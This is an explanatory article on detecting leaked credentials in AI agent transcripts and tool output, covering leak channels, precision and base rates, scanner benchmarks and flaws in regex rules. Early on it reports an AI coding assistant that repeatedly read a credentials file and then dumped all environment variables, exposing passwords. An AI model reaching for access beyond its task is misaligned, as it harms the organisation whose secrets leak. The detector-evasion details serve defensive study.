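# Detecting secrets in AI agent outputs with regular expressions, entropy and dictionaries

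## Secrets, agent outputs and how a detector is scored

Secret detection is the automatic search of text for strings that grant access to whoever holds them: passwords, API keys (which a program uses to identify itself to another), access tokens, private keys and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. Programmers have long left such strings in source code by accident, and most detectors were written to find them there. An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop and calls tools such as a shell or a file reader. It produces a lot of text besides its final answer, and a secret can appear in any part of it.

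TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* (November 2026) reported that a quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token for GitLab, a service that hosts code. The token was in a configuration file that also held production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and the credentials of a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. When it later worked on a fresh copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables (named settings that an operating system passes to programs), which exposed more passwords. It then produced a message that acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials. The account comes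 from NordLayer, which sells the monitoring product it used to observe the session.

### Where agent output can carry a secret

No attacker took part in this. Agent software appends whatever a tool returns to the conversation, and the conversation goes to the model's provider with the next request. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, distinguish seven channels through which an agent system can leak. With examples from coding agents filled in, they are:

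- Replies to the user, for instance when an agent repeats a key while explaining what it did.
- Tool-call arguments, such as a shell command with a password typed into it.
- Tool results. These include file contents, as in the NordLayer case, and anything a script prints during debugging, which passes into the model's context, as *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, describe an Azure OpenAI key that entered a transcript because a command had listed the running processes and one of them had the key in its command line.
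- Messages from one agent to another.
- Memory files that an agent keeps between sessions. Apiiro, an application security company, found real credentials in such files in public code repositories, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*.
- Logs and session transcripts.
- Commits (saved changes to a code repository) and other files that the agent leaves behind, pictures included. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* covers a case in which coding agents had put the images in public repositories so that reviewers could see them. A detector that reads only text would pass over a password in such a picture.

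*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) gives a rough idea of where secrets appear in an agent's transcripts. Khan and K S searched every transcript of one coding agent on one developer's workstation, covering 45 sessions and 102,233 records from April to October 2026. They looked for GitHub, AWS and Slack token formats, private key headers and password assignments. They found matches in 1,326 records from 16 sessions, of which 44 (about 3%) were in the human's prompts, 654 in the agent's messages and 628 in its tool arguments. They counted matches without storing the values, so it is unclear how many were real. They class 208 as high-confidence tokens, but these include only five distinct tokens, each appearing about forty times on average.

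Checking only the replies would miss much of this. El Yagoubi and colleagues measured leaks of private data such as medical and financial records, not necessarily credentials. In their multi-agent tests, the final answer leaked something in 27.2% of runs and the messages between agents did in 68.8%. At least one of final answer, messages and shared memory leaked in 68.9% of runs. They report that an audit of final answers misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is 68.9 minus 27.2, so it is a share of all runs. The audit would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) observes that some agent output disappears before anyone stores it in a form a scanner could read, so scanning the repository afterwards would not catch everything either.

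### Four kinds of secret and three ways to find them

Some secrets are easier to detect because their issuers give them a recognisable format. A classic GitHub access token, for example, starts with "ghp_" followed by 36 letters or digits. Other issuers use random strings with no marker. The secret half of an AWS key pair is 40 characters long and, without context, could be mistaken for a file hash or an internal identifier.

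Passwords that people choose are even harder to detect, because they are short and often contain words. According to Apiiro, as reported by Cybernews, scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string. A password typed after a database command has neither, and two widely used scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, mostly miss it. The last kind of secret is the recovery phrase, usually 12 or 24 ordinary words from a fixed list of 2,048. Wallet software derives the keys to someone's funds from this phrase, so anyone who has the full sequence of otherwise harmless words can access the wallet.

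Detectors use three methods, alone or together:

- A *regular expression* is a pattern that describes the shape of a string, such as the GitHub format above. It works well where the issuer fixed the shape, and for other secrets it has to lean on the surrounding text, typically a variable name such as "token".
- An *entropy* check measures how random a string looks, usually by Shannon entropy, the average information per character in bits, computed from how often each character occurs in the string. Long random keys score high, but so do many hashes and identifiers, while a short password or a recovery phrase scores much like ordinary text.
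- A *dictionary* is a list of words: a context dictionary makes a string suspect because "password" stands beside it, and an exclusion list discards a candidate because it contains, say, "example". A dictionary can also match the secret itself, as when a detector looks for twelve recovery words in a row.

Scanners commonly use a regular expression to find candidate secrets, then an entropy threshold or a word list to discard some of them.

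### Precision, recall and the base rate

Recall is the share of real secrets that raise an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are real secrets. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that raise an alert; *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) writes it as Pr(A|¬I), the probability of an alert A when there is no intrusion I. A detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision when secrets are rare, because even a small share of the many harmless outputs can produce more alerts than the few real secrets do.

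Suppose agents produce 100,000 outputs and 100 of them contain a secret. A detector with 90% recall finds 90 and misses 10. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless outputs. The reviewer gets 1,089 alerts, of which 90 are real, so precision is about 8%.

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 999 | about 8% |
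| 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | about 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 10 | about 90% |

In general, if b is the base rate (the share of outputs with a secret), r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

Raising recall hardly improves precision. At a false-positive rate of 1%, even a detector that found all 100 secrets would reach a precision of only 9%. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, using the term "base-rate fallacy". Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that the field still lacked a clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

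Precision also depends on how common secrets are in the data, so a figure from one data set does not carry over to another. On a test set where half of the items are real secrets, the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 99%. On the agent outputs above, its precision is 8%. The rate of one secret per thousand outputs used there is a guess. For comparison, Khan and K S found 208 high-confidence matches among 102,233 records, or about two in a thousand, but the records came from a single developer, whose logs may not resemble anyone else's.

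Another difficulty with their data is whether to count distinct secrets or occurrences. A detector that missed one of the five tokens would have 80% recall by distinct secret, but its recall by occurrence could be 99% or 30%, depending on how often the missed token appeared.

False positives also affect the field's headline numbers. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports about 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The rise is only about 21% against the company's original 2024 figure of 23,770,171, which *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) still cites. GitGuardian has since improved its false-positive filter and reapplied it to data back to 2021, which lowered the 2024 count to about 21 million. The company sells secret detection and has an interest in a large total, and its claim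 that the filter is at least 99% precise rests on an internal evaluation. The count is still useful for showing the scale and mix of leaked secrets. Service-specific detectors found 55.4% of the 2025 secrets, and the rest are what the company calls generic, meaning passwords, private keys and custom tokens.

The same report compares commits that list Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author with public commits overall. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of the Claude Code commits and 1.5% of all public commits. From April, the Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines, so the difference per line of code may have been small. By December, the two leak rates were nearly equal.

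### When the detector acts by itself

A detector can report to a reviewer, or it can block the output or redact the string before the text goes anywhere. NordLayer's product offers the second option for some prompts, according to TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'*. The incident with the configuration file shows why blocking or redacting is attractive, since a report after the first session would have come too late for that session, though in time for the other nine.

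Errors do more harm when a detector redacts matches than when it only raises alerts. A false alert takes up some of a reviewer's time while the agent keeps working. But a false redaction changes the text the agent works from, and removing a commit hash or test identifier can make the next command fail. Khan and K S's sessions averaged about 2,270 records each. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector that redacted every match would damage about 23 harmless records per session. At 0.01%, it would damage about one record in every four or five sessions.

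Missed secrets are also harder to correct with a blocking detector. A reviewer's tool can rescan a stored log with better rules, or check with the issuing service whether a candidate still works, which practitioners call live validation. A blocking detector gets only one pass, which must be quick. Xia and Park's rule-based rewriting takes a median of 14 microseconds per agent turn. They add a small language model as an optional second detector, but keep it off the fast path because it takes about 742 milliseconds.

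Even a correct redaction can stop an agent from doing its job. Xia and Park ran four models on 200 synthetic workflow tasks. With the raw transcripts, the models solved between 93.5% and 100% of the tasks. With generic redaction, which replaces file paths and keys with plain labels, all four solved only 2.5%. SlotGuard keeps the shape of each path and swaps each key for a fake one in the same format. With it, the models solved between 89.5% and 100%. Hiding the paths may account for much of the drop under generic redaction, and a detector that looks only for secrets would not hide them. But in a separate trial, a small model solved 50% of the tasks when SlotGuard ran without the fake keys and 83.3% with the full system. That trial had only 12 tasks, so the difference is four tasks.

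### Known and unknown secrets

All of this assumes that the detector doesn't already have a copy of the secret, but sometimes it does. A secret is *known* if the detector already has its value, and *unknown* if the detector has to rely on what the string looks like and the text around it.

A known secret can be found by searching for its exact value. A long random key almost never appears by chance, so there are almost no false alerts and the base rate stops mattering. Testers use this when they plant a canary, a unique fake secret whose appearance anywhere else proves a leak. A known password that is also an ordinary word can still cause false alerts. An exact search also misses a secret that the agent has encoded or split in two. Splitting defeats pattern-based redaction too. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in test sessions, 200 of them in split form, and both of the simpler redactors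 they compared with SlotGuard missed all 200.

Both situations occurred in the NordLayer incident. The company could have copied every value in the configuration file into a filter, and an exact search would then have caught the contents in each of the ten sessions. The environment variables held additional credentials that would not have been on that list, so a filter could have detected them only by their format, their randomness and the variable names beside them.

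## Nine scanners on one benchmark, and what recall was measured against

Measuring how well a scanner finds unknown secrets requires text in which someone has already marked them. Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023) published a collection of such source code in *SecretBench*, and several of the same researchers then ran nine scanners on it. The scores are for software versions from 2022 and 2023, so they are out of date, but the way the researchers measured recall is still worth understanding because later benchmarks have similar problems.

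### Building the benchmark

Basak and colleagues began with 761 regular expressions, 751 of them copied from TruffleHog's source code. They ran these over a Google copy of public GitHub repositories and found matches in about 2.2 million. After they dropped forks, inactive projects and projects with few commits or contributors, 89,070 remained. An algorithm then picked a small set of 818 in which each common pattern appeared in at least ten repositories and each rarer one in at least two. The set contains a wide variety of secrets, though not in the proportions of a random sample of GitHub.

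They then ran TruffleHog and Gitleaks over the full history of each repository, which produced 97,479 candidates. Two of the authors independently labelled every candidate as real or not, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Of the candidates, 15,084 were real secrets, with 4,014 distinct values. Private keys, API keys and authentication tokens make up 92% of the real secrets, and passwords only 1%.

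To check 200 of the labels, the researchers emailed developers. Of the 56 who replied, 44 agreed with the label, 6 disagreed and 6 were unsure. For ethical reasons, nobody tested the credentials on the services that issued them. A "real" secret in SecretBench is therefore a string that two people judged to be a secret after reading the code, and its owner may have revoked it years earlier.

### Scoring the nine tools

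*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested five open-source and four proprietary scanners on SecretBench. Some tools include surrounding code in their findings, and some print a multi-line private key on a single line, so an exact comparison with the benchmark's secrets would have missed many correct alerts. The researchers instead used two measures of string similarity and counted a match if either passed a threshold. They checked 100 reported secrets per tool by hand and found that this procedure had labelled 97% correctly. An alert that matched no real secret in SecretBench counted as a false positive.

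They measured recall in two ways. For recall by occurrence, a tool had to report the right commit, file and line for each of the 15,084 occurrences. For recall by distinct secret, it only had to report the secret somewhere in the repository. The denominator for this second measure was 4,457, more than the 4,014 distinct values in the benchmark, probably because a value found in two repositories counts twice. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall by distinct secret.

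| Tool | Alerts | Precision | Recall by occurrence | Recall by distinct secret | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 86% | 88% | 0.60 |
| GitHub Secret Scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 3% | 36% | 0.48 |
| Commercial X (name withheld) | 86,607 | 25% | 22% | 48% | 0.32 |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 19% | 23% | 46% | 0.26 |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 31% | 52% | 0.11 |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 4% | 21% | 0.08 |
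| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | not measurable | 17% | 0.04 |
| Whispers | 416,516 | 1% | 1% | 38% | 0.02 |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 1% | not measurable | 67% | 0.02 |

Five of the nine tools had a precision below 7%. SpectralOps's precision was even lower than the table indicates, since 4,777 of its 1.5 million alerts (0.3%) were correct.

GitHub's scanner had the best precision, but its recall is less certain. The text of the comparison gives 6%, which matches neither figure in the paper's table. *AssetHarvester*, a later paper from the same group (Basak, English and colleagues, 2024), uses 3%. With 1,721 alerts, the scanner could hardly have located more than 11% of the 15,084 occurrences even if every alert had been right. The 36% is more useful to an owner who wants to revoke a leaked key, because one alert per key is enough for that, but a tool that redacts agent output has to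 catch every copy.

The 36% may be too high. GitHub's scanner raised 1,292 correct alerts, yet the researchers credited it with 1,606 distinct secrets, so some alerts must have matched more than one. The loose string matching could explain this, because two different private keys start with the same header and one of the similarity measures gives extra weight to the start of a string.

### Causes of false alerts and misses

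The researchers read 50 false positives and 50 misses from each tool. Generic rules caused many of the false positives. One Whispers rule matched any string ending in "key" or "token", so it flagged placeholders such as "testkey" and "sampletoken". TruffleHog's rule for GitLab tokens required the word "gitlab" nearby, but it accepted any run of 20 to 22 letters, digits, hyphens or equals signs. It still matched "add-a-file-using-the-", which is part of the address of a GitLab help page.

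Entropy was another source of false positives. Basak and colleagues compare a random-looking string of 47 characters with the dummy text "ThisIsAReallyLongString". By Shannon's formula, the first scores 4.12 bits per character and the second 4.09 (the paper swaps the two values). A threshold that accepts the random string will in practice accept the dummy text too. The scanners also flagged many commit hashes as secrets.

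The scanners missed secrets for other reasons. TruffleHog had no rules for the keys of two services, IGDB and Mashape. ggshield skipped HTML files to avoid false positives, although SecretBench has 1,337 real secrets in HTML files, and only three other file types have more. Some rules were badly written, such as one in Whispers that looked for the word "key" or "token" in the wrong place.

Live validation removed most of the false alerts. When TruffleHog reported only credentials that the issuing service accepted, its precision rose from 6% to 90% and its output fell from about 91,000 alerts to 611. About 550 of those were correct, which would put its recall at roughly 12% of the distinct secrets. Recall fell partly because revoked keys, which fail validation, still count as real secrets in SecretBench.

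### Secrets missing from the denominator

Nobody knows how many real secrets the 818 repositories hold. SecretBench contains only those that TruffleHog or Gitleaks flagged and the two readers confirmed. A password in a form that neither tool recognised is not among the 15,084 confirmed secrets, so missing it did not lower any tool's recall.

So the 88% for Gitleaks is a share of the secrets that Gitleaks and TruffleHog could detect between them. If, hypothetically, the two tools covered only 70% of the real secrets, the recall of Gitleaks would be about 0.7 × 88%, or 62%. The true coverage can't be estimated from SecretBench.

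For the other seven tools, the gap could also lower precision. If SpectralOps found a real password that the two source tools had missed, the comparison counted it as a false positive. The researchers sorted a sample of false positives by cause, but they don't report how many were real secrets. They acknowledge a bias towards Gitleaks and TruffleHog, and say they had no other public data set to check against. The bias didn't help both tools equally, since TruffleHog found only 52% of the distinct secrets in a benchmark it was used to build.

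Other studies have also relied on a scanner's own output. *Argus* (2025) describes a survey of 2,022 repository backups that at first assumed everything TruffleHog reported was correct, because checking each result by hand was too much work. By that standard, TruffleHog has perfect precision and recall. A random sample of 2,000 results then showed that false positives were common.

SecretBench also contains duplicates, which, according to *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026), inflate the scores of machine-learning detectors built and tested on it. How a test corpus is put together can change the results of ordinary scanners too, so *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) does not rank the three tools it compares.

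### Ground truth from a language model

In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) built a list of secrets without using the output of the scanners under test. The list came from the JavaScript that one organisation's web applications send to every visitor's browser. Build software can insert a credential into these files after the last scan of the source code, so a repository scanner misses it. Of about 2,000 web assets, 113 exposed at least one credential.

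Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, read the files and listed every value it judged to be a serious secret. A human analyst reviewed the list and added secrets the model had missed. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, separately judged the 247 candidates from Claude and agreed on 207 of them (84%). The resulting list, called GT-194, contains 194 distinct credentials.

A second paper, *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026), uses a similar list, GT-198, of 198 values from 56 applications in the same organisation. The paper is about SecretSifter, a web traffic scanner that Gorijala wrote and that was also included in the first test.

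| Scanner | Found in GT-194 | Recall, GT-194 | Precision, GT-194 | Recall, GT-198 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 151 | 77.8% | 86.3% | 79.8% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 36.6% | 89.9% | 35.9% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 32.5% | 4.3% | 31.8% |
| JSluice | 62 | 32.0% | 41.1% | 31.3% |
| Titus | 40 | 20.6% | 78.4% | 20.2% |
| JSMiner | 12 | 6.2% | 66.7% | 6.1% |
| Nuclei | 7 | 3.6% | 100% | 3.5% |
| Sensitive Discoverer | 7 | 3.6% | 46.7% | 3.5% |
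| Cariddi | 2 | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |

All nine scanners and Claude missed 27 of the 194 credentials, which are on the list only because a person read the files. SecretSifter found every credential that the other eight scanners found, so if recall had been measured against a list built from the nine scanners' findings, which is roughly how SecretBench was built, that list would have had 151 entries.

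| Source of the list | Entries | SecretSifter's recall | TruffleHog's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine scanners | 151 | 100% | 47% |
| Claude alone | 166 | 90% | 42% |
| Claude and the analyst | 194 | 78% | 37% |

The scanners' findings are the same in every row. Even the recall figures in the last row may be too high, because a secret that both Claude and the analyst overlooked would not be counted. Gorijala points this out about GT-198.

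Gorijala warns in the same paper that SecretSifter's rules and the benchmark come from the same organisation, and that several of the rules were written knowing which kinds of credential that organisation used. Two of those kinds account for 91 of the 198 values. They are keys for Azure API Management, a Microsoft gateway service, and encrypted settings stored next to the key that decrypts them. Gorijala therefore describes the recall as performance in a familiar setting, which does not predict how SecretSifter would do elsewhere.

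In another test in the first paper, Gorijala gave four of the rival scanners six extra regular expressions for the most common kinds of secret in GT-194. TruffleHog's recall on a subset of 129 credentials rose from 7.0% to 49.6%. The second paper reports that, with these rules, the best rivals were statistically indistinguishable from SecretSifter on the unencrypted values. Much of the difference in recall on those values therefore depended on whether a scanner already had rules for the credentials this organisation used.

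The rivals' scores in the table are also hard to interpret. According to the first paper, four of the rivals had the extra rules. The second paper reports the same hit counts but says that every tool ran with its default settings. That can't be true of JSluice, because the first paper reports that its built-in rules found nothing in these files. But one of the extra rules matches any 32-character hexadecimal string, so it should have matched the 54 Azure gateway keys, which have that format, and the first paper reports that the four tools found none of them.

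SecretSifter's own figures are also inconsistent. It misses 5 credentials in the breakdown by type but 43 in the total. Gorijala explains that some credentials have more than one type label, but the counts for the eight types add up to exactly 194, so no credential can have been counted under two types. The ranking may well be right, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

The two lists also differ in what counts as a secret. GT-198 includes 40 application identifiers and resource addresses that grant no access by themselves. Gorijala kept them because an attacker needs them to use a stolen Azure password. The first paper left out 249 values of this kind because they would have inflated the scores. With them, SecretSifter's recall would have been 90% and TruffleHog's 16%.

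### How far the figures apply to agents

None of these corpora consists of agent output. SecretBench and CredData, another labelled collection, come from code repositories, and GT-194 and GT-198 come from web pages. Credentials in agent text can appear in other forms. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* notes that existing detectors look for secrets as quoted strings in a program, while the instructions that extend an agent may contain one in an ordinary sentence.

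The precision figures are unlikely to carry over to agent outputs. About two-thirds of the candidates in SecretBench were random strings and identifiers such as commit hashes, and 99% of these were false. A coding agent that often prints the project's history would produce many more of these false candidates. Recall may hold up better for keys with a fixed format, since a GitHub token looks the same in a chat message as in a configuration file. SecretBench has only 150 passwords, so it provides little evidence about recall for them.

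Labelled agent data exists, but it does not measure recall for secrets that nobody listed in advance. El Yagoubi and colleagues released the logs of 4,979 agent runs, in which the private values came from a list written beforehand for each scenario. These logs can be used to test whether a detector catches the listed values, but a real credential that slipped in by accident would have no label. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests whether seven models send credentials to illegitimate destinations such as phishing sites, and does not test scanners. To measure recall for unlisted secrets in agent output, someone would have to read a sample of transcripts in full and mark every secret, including those no scanner had flagged.

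## Regular expressions: three scanners tested with the text around the key varied

A regular expression that correctly describes a key's format can still miss the key because of the characters directly before or after it. These characters vary a lot in agent output, because the same key can appear in JSON (a data format that agents use for tool calls), a web address, Markdown or an ordinary sentence.

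### The parts of a rule

Gitleaks publishes its rules, and keyclaw, a program that keeps secrets out of traffic to language models, comes with a copy of them. In that copy, which Docs.rs' *keyclaw 0.2.0* reproduces, the regular expression for an Anthropic API key is:

```
\b(sk-ant-api03-[a-zA-Z0-9_\-]{93}AA)(?:[\x60'"\s;]|\\[nr]|$)
```

It has these parts:

- `\b` is a word boundary. It matches a position, not a character: there must be a word character (a letter, digit or underscore) on one side and something else, or the edge of the text, on the other.
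- `sk-ant-api03-` is the prefix.
- `[a-zA-Z0-9_\-]` is the character class, here any letter, digit, underscore or hyphen. `{93}` requires exactly 93 of them, and then come two fixed letters, `AA`.
- The group at the end lists what may follow the key: a backtick (`\x60`), a quotation mark, white space, a semicolon, the codes `\n` and `\r` that many formats use for line breaks, or the end of the text.

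Most rules also have keywords. Gitleaks tries the regular expression only if the text contains the keyword, in this case "sk-ant-api03". Betterleaks, the successor to Gitleaks, does the same with an algorithm that looks for all keywords in one pass, according to Context7. This saves a lot of time, but a badly chosen keyword makes the scanner miss secrets. In the keyclaw copy, the rule for Airtable personal access tokens matches a distinctive string of "pat", 14 letters or digits, a dot and 64 hexadecimal characters, but its only keyword is "airtable". If an agent prints the token without the word "airtable" in the same chunk of text, Gitleaks never tries the regular expression.

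GitLab's *Rule Development Process*, the company's guide to writing detection rules, describes a test that would catch this mistake. GitLab generates random strings from each rule's regular expression and checks that every string contains at least one of the rule's keywords.

The last part of a rule set is its exceptions. Gitleaks skips certain files by path, including images and lock files (which record the exact versions of a program's components), and it discards placeholders such as `${API_KEY}`. Path exceptions stop working when an agent prints one of these files into its transcript, because the scanner then checks the transcript's path instead of the original file's.

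A key for Datadog, a monitoring service, has no prefix and consists of 32 hexadecimal characters, the same format as a common type of file hash. GitLab's rule therefore requires a variable name such as DD_API_KEY or datadogApiKey, then an equals sign or colon, then the key. Software generates the 14 accepted spellings of the name from a short description. GitLab warns that rules of this kind miss keys in comments and function arguments. The Datadog rule would also miss an agent's reply that began "Your Datadog API key is", since none of the 14 spellings contains a space.

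### Prefixes, chance matches and checksums

How well a prefix prevents false alerts depends on its length and characters. The identifier of an AWS key usually starts with AKIA, followed by 16 capitals or digits. Agent output sometimes contains long stretches of encoded data, where AKIA can appear by chance. Base32 encoding, for example, uses the 26 capitals and the digits 2 to 7. In random base32 text, the probability that AKIA starts at any given position is 1 in 32⁴, or 1 in 1,048,576, so a million characters contain about one false prefix on average. Checking the next 16 characters doesn't rule out these false matches, because every base32 character is a capital or a digit.

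An older Gitleaks rule, which a user quotes in GitLab's *Update AWS Secret Detection Pattern*, would do much worse. It accepts AKIA, seven other four-letter prefixes, and A3T followed by any capital or digit. The A3T form has only three fixed characters, so it turns up in base32 text once in 32³ = 32,768 positions. Altogether, the rule would match about 40 times per million characters.

Other encodings are less of a problem. Base64 has 64 symbols, so AKIA appears about once in 17 million positions, and the next 16 characters are all capitals or digits in only about 1 in 10,000 of those cases. The Anthropic prefix can't occur in base32 or standard base64, since neither uses hyphens. A web-safe variant, base64url, does use them, but the 13-character prefix would appear by chance only once in 64¹³ (about 3 × 10²³) positions.

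A word boundary on each side would stop AKIA from matching in the middle of an encoded string, but it would also make the scanner miss real keys that stand directly next to other text. In *My AI agent leaked a secret in a way my own scanner*, 이령 describes a false alert from such a mid-string match in a scanner built for agents. The "obvious" fix removed the false alert but made the scanner miss real keys directly next to other text, so 이령 did not release it. The post gives no counts and does not say whether the fix was a word boundary.

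Some issuers also add a checksum, a few characters computed from the rest of the key. In a classic GitHub token, these are the last six of the 36 characters after "ghp_". Only one of the 62⁶ (about 57 billion) possible endings is correct for any given first 30 characters, so an invented token almost never passes the check. This would be useful when agents write made-up tokens into documentation and tests. A regular expression can't compute a checksum, so the scanner needs extra code to check it after a match. A token with a correct checksum may also no longer work.

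### How the study varied the text

*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, a September 2026 preprint by Shweta Mishra, tests whether rules still work when the text around a key changes. Mishra, the sole author, also wrote GitHub Autopilot, one of the three scanners in the study. To limit bias, Mishra froze the version of Autopilot before the tests and repaired defects only after measuring them.

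Autopilot has 43 rules, plus an entropy check for strings that no rule matches. Mishra's main test covers 24 of the rules, leaving out seven that match fixed structures such as private key headers and twelve that only match next to a particular word. For each of the 24, a program generated random strings from the rule's own regular expression and inserted them into lines of text. Because every string fits its rule's format, the format can't be the reason if the scanner misses one.

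The test used 12 contexts. Ten varied the text around the key: double quotes, single quotes, no quotes, three data and configuration formats (JSON, YAML and dotenv), a web address, a list, a function call and extra white space. In the other two, the key always ended in an underscore or a hyphen. Each combination of rule and context had 120 samples, but only six rules allow a key to end in an underscore and only five allow it to end in a hyphen.

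Mishra recorded which rule fired, because an alert from the fallback rule has a lower severity than one from the right rule. The first version of the test stored the keys in a variable called `SECRET`, and Autopilot found all of them because its generic rules matched that name. Mishra then renamed the variable to `cfg_value`, which no rule matches.

### Keys that end in a hyphen

In the ten contexts that change only the text around the key, the right rule fired for at least 99.76% of the samples. When the key ended in a hyphen, it fired for 52.33%. The hyphen figure covers only the five rules whose keys can end that way, and all five had problems.

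The hyphen may also explain most of the failures in the other contexts. Each context had 2,880 samples, and keys that happened to end in a hyphen would cause about four failures in each. The actual numbers range from one to seven.

| Rule | Length of the last part | Right rule fired | Fallback only | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SendGrid API key | exactly 43 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Google Cloud API key | exactly 35 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
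| OpenAI API key (new format) | 50 or more | 84.2% | 15.8% | 0% |
| JSON Web Token | 10 or more | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Google OAuth token | 68 or more | 89.2% | 0% | 10.8% |

The cause is the `\b` at the end of each rule. A key for SendGrid, an email service, consists of "SG.", 22 characters, a dot and 43 more characters. Suppose the last one is a hyphen, and a quotation mark follows the key:

1. The rule matches the prefix, both groups of characters and the dot.
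2. The final `\b` then needs a word character on exactly one side.
3. Neither the hyphen nor the quotation mark is a word character, so there is no boundary.
4. The rule requires exactly 43 characters in the last part, so it can't end the match earlier, and it fails.

A variable-length rule can leave the hyphen out of the match. The OpenAI rule accepts 50 or more characters, so it can usually stop just before the hyphen, because there is a boundary between the preceding letter and the hyphen. It fails if dropping the hyphen leaves fewer than 50 characters. The percentages for the three variable-length rules therefore depend on the key lengths the generator happened to produce. In ten more runs, these rules fired between 92.5% and 98.3% of the time.

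When a variable-length rule does detect such a key, it reports the key without its last character. A reviewer can find the missing character in the text, but a scanner that uses live validation might discard a working credential because the issuing service would reject the shortened key.

The fallback caught only some of the keys. It matches quoted strings of at least 20 characters, but its character class has no dot. SendGrid keys, Google OAuth tokens and JSON Web Tokens all contain dots, so they triggered no alert when their own rules failed. The fallback caught the Google Cloud and OpenAI keys but gave them medium severity, where their own rules would have given high or critical. It would have missed them in an ordinary sentence without quotation marks.

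### One key in 64

How often this affects a real key depends on how often keys end in a hyphen:

P(failure) = P(ends in a hyphen) × P(failure given that it does).

If the last character is equally likely to be any of 64 symbols, the rule misses one SendGrid key in 64, and one Google Cloud key in 64 gets the wrong severity. Mishra calculates one failure in 591 for Google OAuth tokens, but this counts reporting a shortened token as a success. If the detector must report the complete token, the failure rate is also one in 64.

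JSON Web Tokens, which web services use to keep users logged in, are a special case because those signed with the HS256 method never end in a hyphen. The signature at the end of an HS256 token has 256 bits, and base64url stores six bits per character. The first 42 characters hold 252 bits, and the 43rd holds the remaining four followed by two zeros. The position of that last character in the base64url alphabet, counting from 0, must therefore be a multiple of four, and the hyphen is at position 62. Tokens signed with HS384 can end in a hyphen.

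For an agent that works with only one SendGrid key, this problem arises only if the key ends in a hyphen. The rule then misses every copy that isn't followed by a word character. An organisation with 100 SendGrid keys has about a 79% chance of owning at least one that ends in a hyphen.

Other rule sets contain the same construction. GitLab's *gitleaks.toml* has a rule for GitLab's own access tokens that requires exactly 20 characters, allows hyphens among them and ends in `\b`. Semgrep's *detected-sendgrid-api-key* has the same form, with 43 characters in the last part. Its character class for that part also leaves out the underscore, which is a bigger problem. If SendGrid uses all 64 symbols, as Mishra assumes, about half of the keys have an underscore there (1 − (63/64)⁴³ ≈ 0.49), and the rule would miss them whatever the surrounding text.

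GitLab's guide warns that `\b` can cause misses, but it attributes them to punctuation such as a colon or comma. A comma after a letter is a normal word boundary. The problem arises when the key itself ends in punctuation. Gitleaks contributor baruchiro (2024) had already run into this, reporting in *fix*, the notes on a proposed change, that a test for keys from the hosting company Scalingo sometimes failed and then passed when rerun. The test probably failed because the randomly generated key sometimes ended in a hyphen.

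### A repair that broke two rules

Mishra tried two replacements for the final `\b`. Repair A, `(?=[^\w-]|$)`, requires that no word character or hyphen follows the key. Repair B, `(?![A-Za-z0-9_])`, requires only that no word character follows it. With either repair, all five rules found every key that ended in a hyphen and produced no new alerts on 292,527 lines of real code.

Mishra then added a case that the original rules had handled correctly, a key ending in a letter with a hyphen directly after it, as in "KEY-suffix". With repair A, the SendGrid and Google Cloud rules missed every such key, because the repair forbids any hyphen after the key. With repair B, all five rules fired every time. The three variable-length rules, though, would include "-suffix" in the reported key, because their character classes include letters and hyphens. A redactor would then remove text that isn't part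 of the secret.

Some scanners can't use repair B as it stands because it relies on a lookahead, which tests the next character without including it in the match. GitLab's matching engine does not support lookaheads, and neither does the standard library of Go, the language Gitleaks is written in. In these scanners, `(?:[^A-Za-z0-9_]|$)` would have the same effect, but it includes the next character in the match, so the rule has to capture the key separately.

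### Characters that Gitleaks accepts after a key

Mishra ran the same contexts on Gitleaks 8.21.2 and TruffleHog 3.82.13, using ten types of key. The test keys were generated from Autopilot's rules, although the paper says elsewhere that they came from each tool's own rules. Mishra first gave each scanner ordinary quoted keys and treated the rule that fired as the correct one for that type. Types that a scanner didn't recognise even in this form did not count towards its score.

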